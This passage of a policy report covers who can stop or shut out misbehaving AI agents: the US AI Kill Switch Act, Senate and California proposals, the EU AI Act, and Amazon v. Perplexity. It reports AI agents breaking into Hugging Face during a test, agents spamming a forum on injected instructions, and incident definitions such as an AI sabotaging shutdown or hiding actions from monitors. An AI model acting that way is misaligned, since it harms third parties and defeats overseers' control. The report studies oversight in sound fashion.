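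In urgent cases, it may be enough for the operator to answer narrow questions. A victim could send it a suspicious account name, and the operator could check its logs and say whether the name appears, without handing over the logs. This resembles Swift's trial in that each organisation keeps its own records and shares only what helps to find a match.

### Reports that nobody can check

An operator has to decide whether a complaint is true, and a victim has to decide whether the operator's explanation is true. MJ Rathbun's operator posted on the agent's blog, which showed that the operator controlled the blog, but not that the published instructions were real or that nobody had ordered the attack. AISI was in a much better position because it had records of all 122 runs, which staff searched with software and then reviewed by hand. It also planned an independent review by METR, though the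 two had not yet settled its scope when AISI published.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the records of its agents' actions and add them to a shared log that reveals any later changes. The signature commits the organisation to one version of events, so it can't quietly produce a different one after a complaint, though it doesn't prove that the recorded actions took place. They cite AIUC-1, an existing standard for AI agents, which discusses such logs within a single organisation, but they give no example of separate companies using one together. Even if companies shared a log, an anonymous operator on the open internet would have no obligation to take part.

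### Formats and contact points

SAFE's draft is the most concrete proposal for a common report, since it specifies the events, the records and the deadlines. But organisations can fill in the same form and mean different things. Reid and colleagues warn that a field such as "authorised" may mean different things to each side of an exchange. In an incident report, "stopped" could mean that the operator had ended the agent's process, or only that it had cancelled one token. A victim that wrongly assumed the process had ended might lower its defences too early. Organisations could avoid this by agreeing on definitions along with the form, and SAFE's public comment period was a chance to do so.

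A common form doesn't help a victim much if they don't know where to send it. In conventional cybersecurity, computer emergency response teams pass warnings between organisations that may never have dealt with each other. Reid and colleagues see these teams as a model for handling incidents that spread across several agent platforms, but say that no standards body has brought the platforms' operators together to set up an equivalent.

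## Who may lawfully order an agent to be stopped or shut out?

A forum that finds the right contact for a spamming agent can ask the operator to stop it, but the operator may refuse. Overruling the operator takes legal authority. A law could require developers to be able to halt their own models, let a government order a halt, or let a service exclude agents it doesn't want. In the United States, the first two kinds of law are still mostly proposals.

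| Power | What it reaches | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's duty to be able to halt its model | Under the House bill, one account or the whole model. Under the EU's AI Act, the high-risk system in use | Proposed in Congress and California. EU law includes it, but with a delayed start |
| A government's power to order a halt | Under the House bill, one account or the whole model. Under California's plan, a model | Proposed in Congress and California. The EU can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market |
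| A service's right to exclude an agent | One agent, or every agent of one brand, but only at that service | Rests mainly on terms of service and technical blocks |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would cover a company that runs an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so the thresholds could change.

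A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- Stop inference, the computing that produces a model's output.
- End users' access to the system.
- Suspend access for an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or DHS considers a risk.
- Shut the system down.

Account suspension is the measure in the bill that best fits a single misbehaving agent. The clause covers breaches of the law or of the company's own terms, as well as catastrophic risks. But it only requires the company to be able to suspend an account, and the bill gives a forum that an agent is spamming no way to make the company do so.

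The bill also lists milder measures that DHS must consider when it writes the detailed rules. One is throttling, which means slowing the model's output, restricting users' access or reducing the system's computing power. A company might also disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill never defines "suspend" or "shut down". Shutting down presumably means more than stopping inference or ending access, since the bill lists all three separately, but it doesn't specify whether a company would also have to stop using the model internally. DHS would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days. The lack of a definition could matter, since OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of their main model during the July shutdown.

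#### Who gives the order

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred before ordering measures proportionate to it, which could include any of the four above. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that DHS would get no direct access to the company's servers.

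The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while DHS decided. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

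Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

#### Which incidents would count

Four kinds of event would count as covered incidents:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
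- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown control.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could include an agent that follows injected instructions and spams a forum, if the agent runs on a covered system. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order. Suspending one account would be a sensible response to the spam.

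Yet the bill might not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that OpenAI's agents were taking a test. DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The UK AI Security Institute's incident raises the same question about the exemption. The bill would also apply only if the company offered the system to third parties, which could exclude an unreleased model.

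Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone would have to introduce it again in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

### The Senate bill and California's plan

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, has proposed a broader requirement in the AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The developer would decide when to use the switch, so the bill would not give the government power to order a halt.

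On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that a broad mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. The objection blocked unanimous consent, but the Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

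California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether an AI kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not impose a kill switch. Newsom had vetoed a bill containing one in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2025 he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, mostly those involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm.

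The agencies' report recommends letting state officials halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

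These are recommendations, and California can't yet order such a shutdown. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December.

Congress could also limit what California may do. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast doesn't mention shutdown orders in its summary of those areas. One of the sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective, but had not published revised text by 26 November.

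### The EU's stop button

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters when, for example, an agent is stopped halfway through moving customer records.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The company that supplies a system and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can ask the supplier for its logs, but the logging rules give a harmed website no right to see them.

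These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Under the new timetable, companies would have to provide the stop button from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on what its supplier intends it for, so a general-purpose agent doesn't qualify just because someone could use it for a high-risk task. An agent sold to screen job applicants would normally qualify, but one sold to book travel would not. If an employer repurposed a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, the employer could take on the supplier's duties. Andrew's gym agent would probably fall outside these rules, and the Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal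 purposes from the duties of users.

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that agents run on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. This power is meant for regulating a market and applies to the whole model, so it would be a slow and excessive response to one agent's spam.

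### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether a service can use computer-crime law to shut out an agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

In its case against Perplexity, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Perplexity's agents kept accessing Amazon after Amazon formally demanded that the company stop. On 9 March 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, and barred its agents from Amazon while the case continued.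 The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold a week later.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would.
2. When the user gives its assistant a task, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
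3. Those servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes a person who gains access without permission. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

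Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court, so Amazon could still win on other grounds.

The ruling doesn't force Amazon to admit Comet. A footnote leaves the company free to regulate access through its terms of service, as Eric Goldman points out in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges also limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways.

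They did not decide whether a service may demand that an agent identify itself. But Amazon can set terms for its users, so it could presumably require them to use only agents that identify themselves, and close the accounts of users who break this rule. United Airlines' ban on unauthorised agents could rest on similar terms. The service would then be enforcing its rule against customers instead of the company that built the agent. It would still have to recognise the agent, which is difficult when the agent's requests come from an ordinary browser on a customer's computer.

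The result might differ if a company ran its agent in a browser on its own servers. Those servers would connect to Amazon directly, so a court might find that the company had accessed the site.

The ruling also leaves open the harder question of how the law treats agents that break in without anyone telling them to. The CFAA requires that a person intentionally gain access, but the user of such an agent may not have intended that. Other laws may fill the gap. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

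### Would a mandatory switch help?

Supporters of the bill want a last resort that works if a company loses control of its model or refuses to stop it. Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority to shut AI systems down because they now take actions as well as answer questions. The government already has some cruder powers, such as export controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the bill's sponsors say the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. These controls limit who may use a model, so they are a poor way to stop one that is already misbehaving.

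Shutdown is a more convincing last resort if someone has tested it. The House bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but it doesn't require a drill, and it requires checks only after an emergency order. DHS might add tests through its rules. California's plan is better on this point. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the September order asked for proposals for an independent organisation to keep verifying that the switch works. The November report proposes that developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

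Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

The House bill's text partly supports the first objection. DHS can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, and a company has up to 15 days to report one. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, about 163 actions an hour, agents could take about 58,700 actions in that time. California's report proposes cutting the state's own 15-day reporting limit to 48 hours, in which agents could still take about 7,800 actions.

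DHS can act before an incident causes damage. If an AI system hid its actions from a monitor, that would qualify as an incident even if the system had done no other harm. California's version goes further by letting officials act on an imminent threat. Neither version would stop an agent that does all its harm in the first few minutes, so the company's own monitors and staff would have to do that.

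Critics also fear that a shutdown could disrupt hospitals, banks and other services that depend on a model. Under the House bill, DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and may require companies to prepare a backup. Emergency orders have a weaker safeguard. They must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself, and it sets no date or condition for ending an order. A hospital could lose a tool it relies on while the developer waits up to five days for a decision on its appeal. California's requirements address this concern better because an order must use the least restrictive measure and be lifted when the danger passes.

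Paul's worry about medical software applies less to the House bill than to Kennedy's. A company selling a prescription checker would rarely earn $500 million a year from a covered system, so the House bill would seldom require it to have its own kill switch. Its product could still stop working if the model it relies on went offline.

The objection about copies run by other people is largely correct. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer would not meet the House bill's revenue threshold. The bill requires DHS to consider how developers release their models when it updates the definitions, but changing a definition cannot recall a downloaded copy. The bill could still apply to some copies on rented computers, because a large cloud company that hosted an expensive open model and earned enough from it might itself be covered.

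Lieu replies that the urgent problem is closed models, which only their developers can run or license. In an August interview, which his office published as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he said these models were already hacking other companies. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face. But the best open models are only some months behind the closed ones, so a switch that works only on closed models may soon miss systems that can do the same things.
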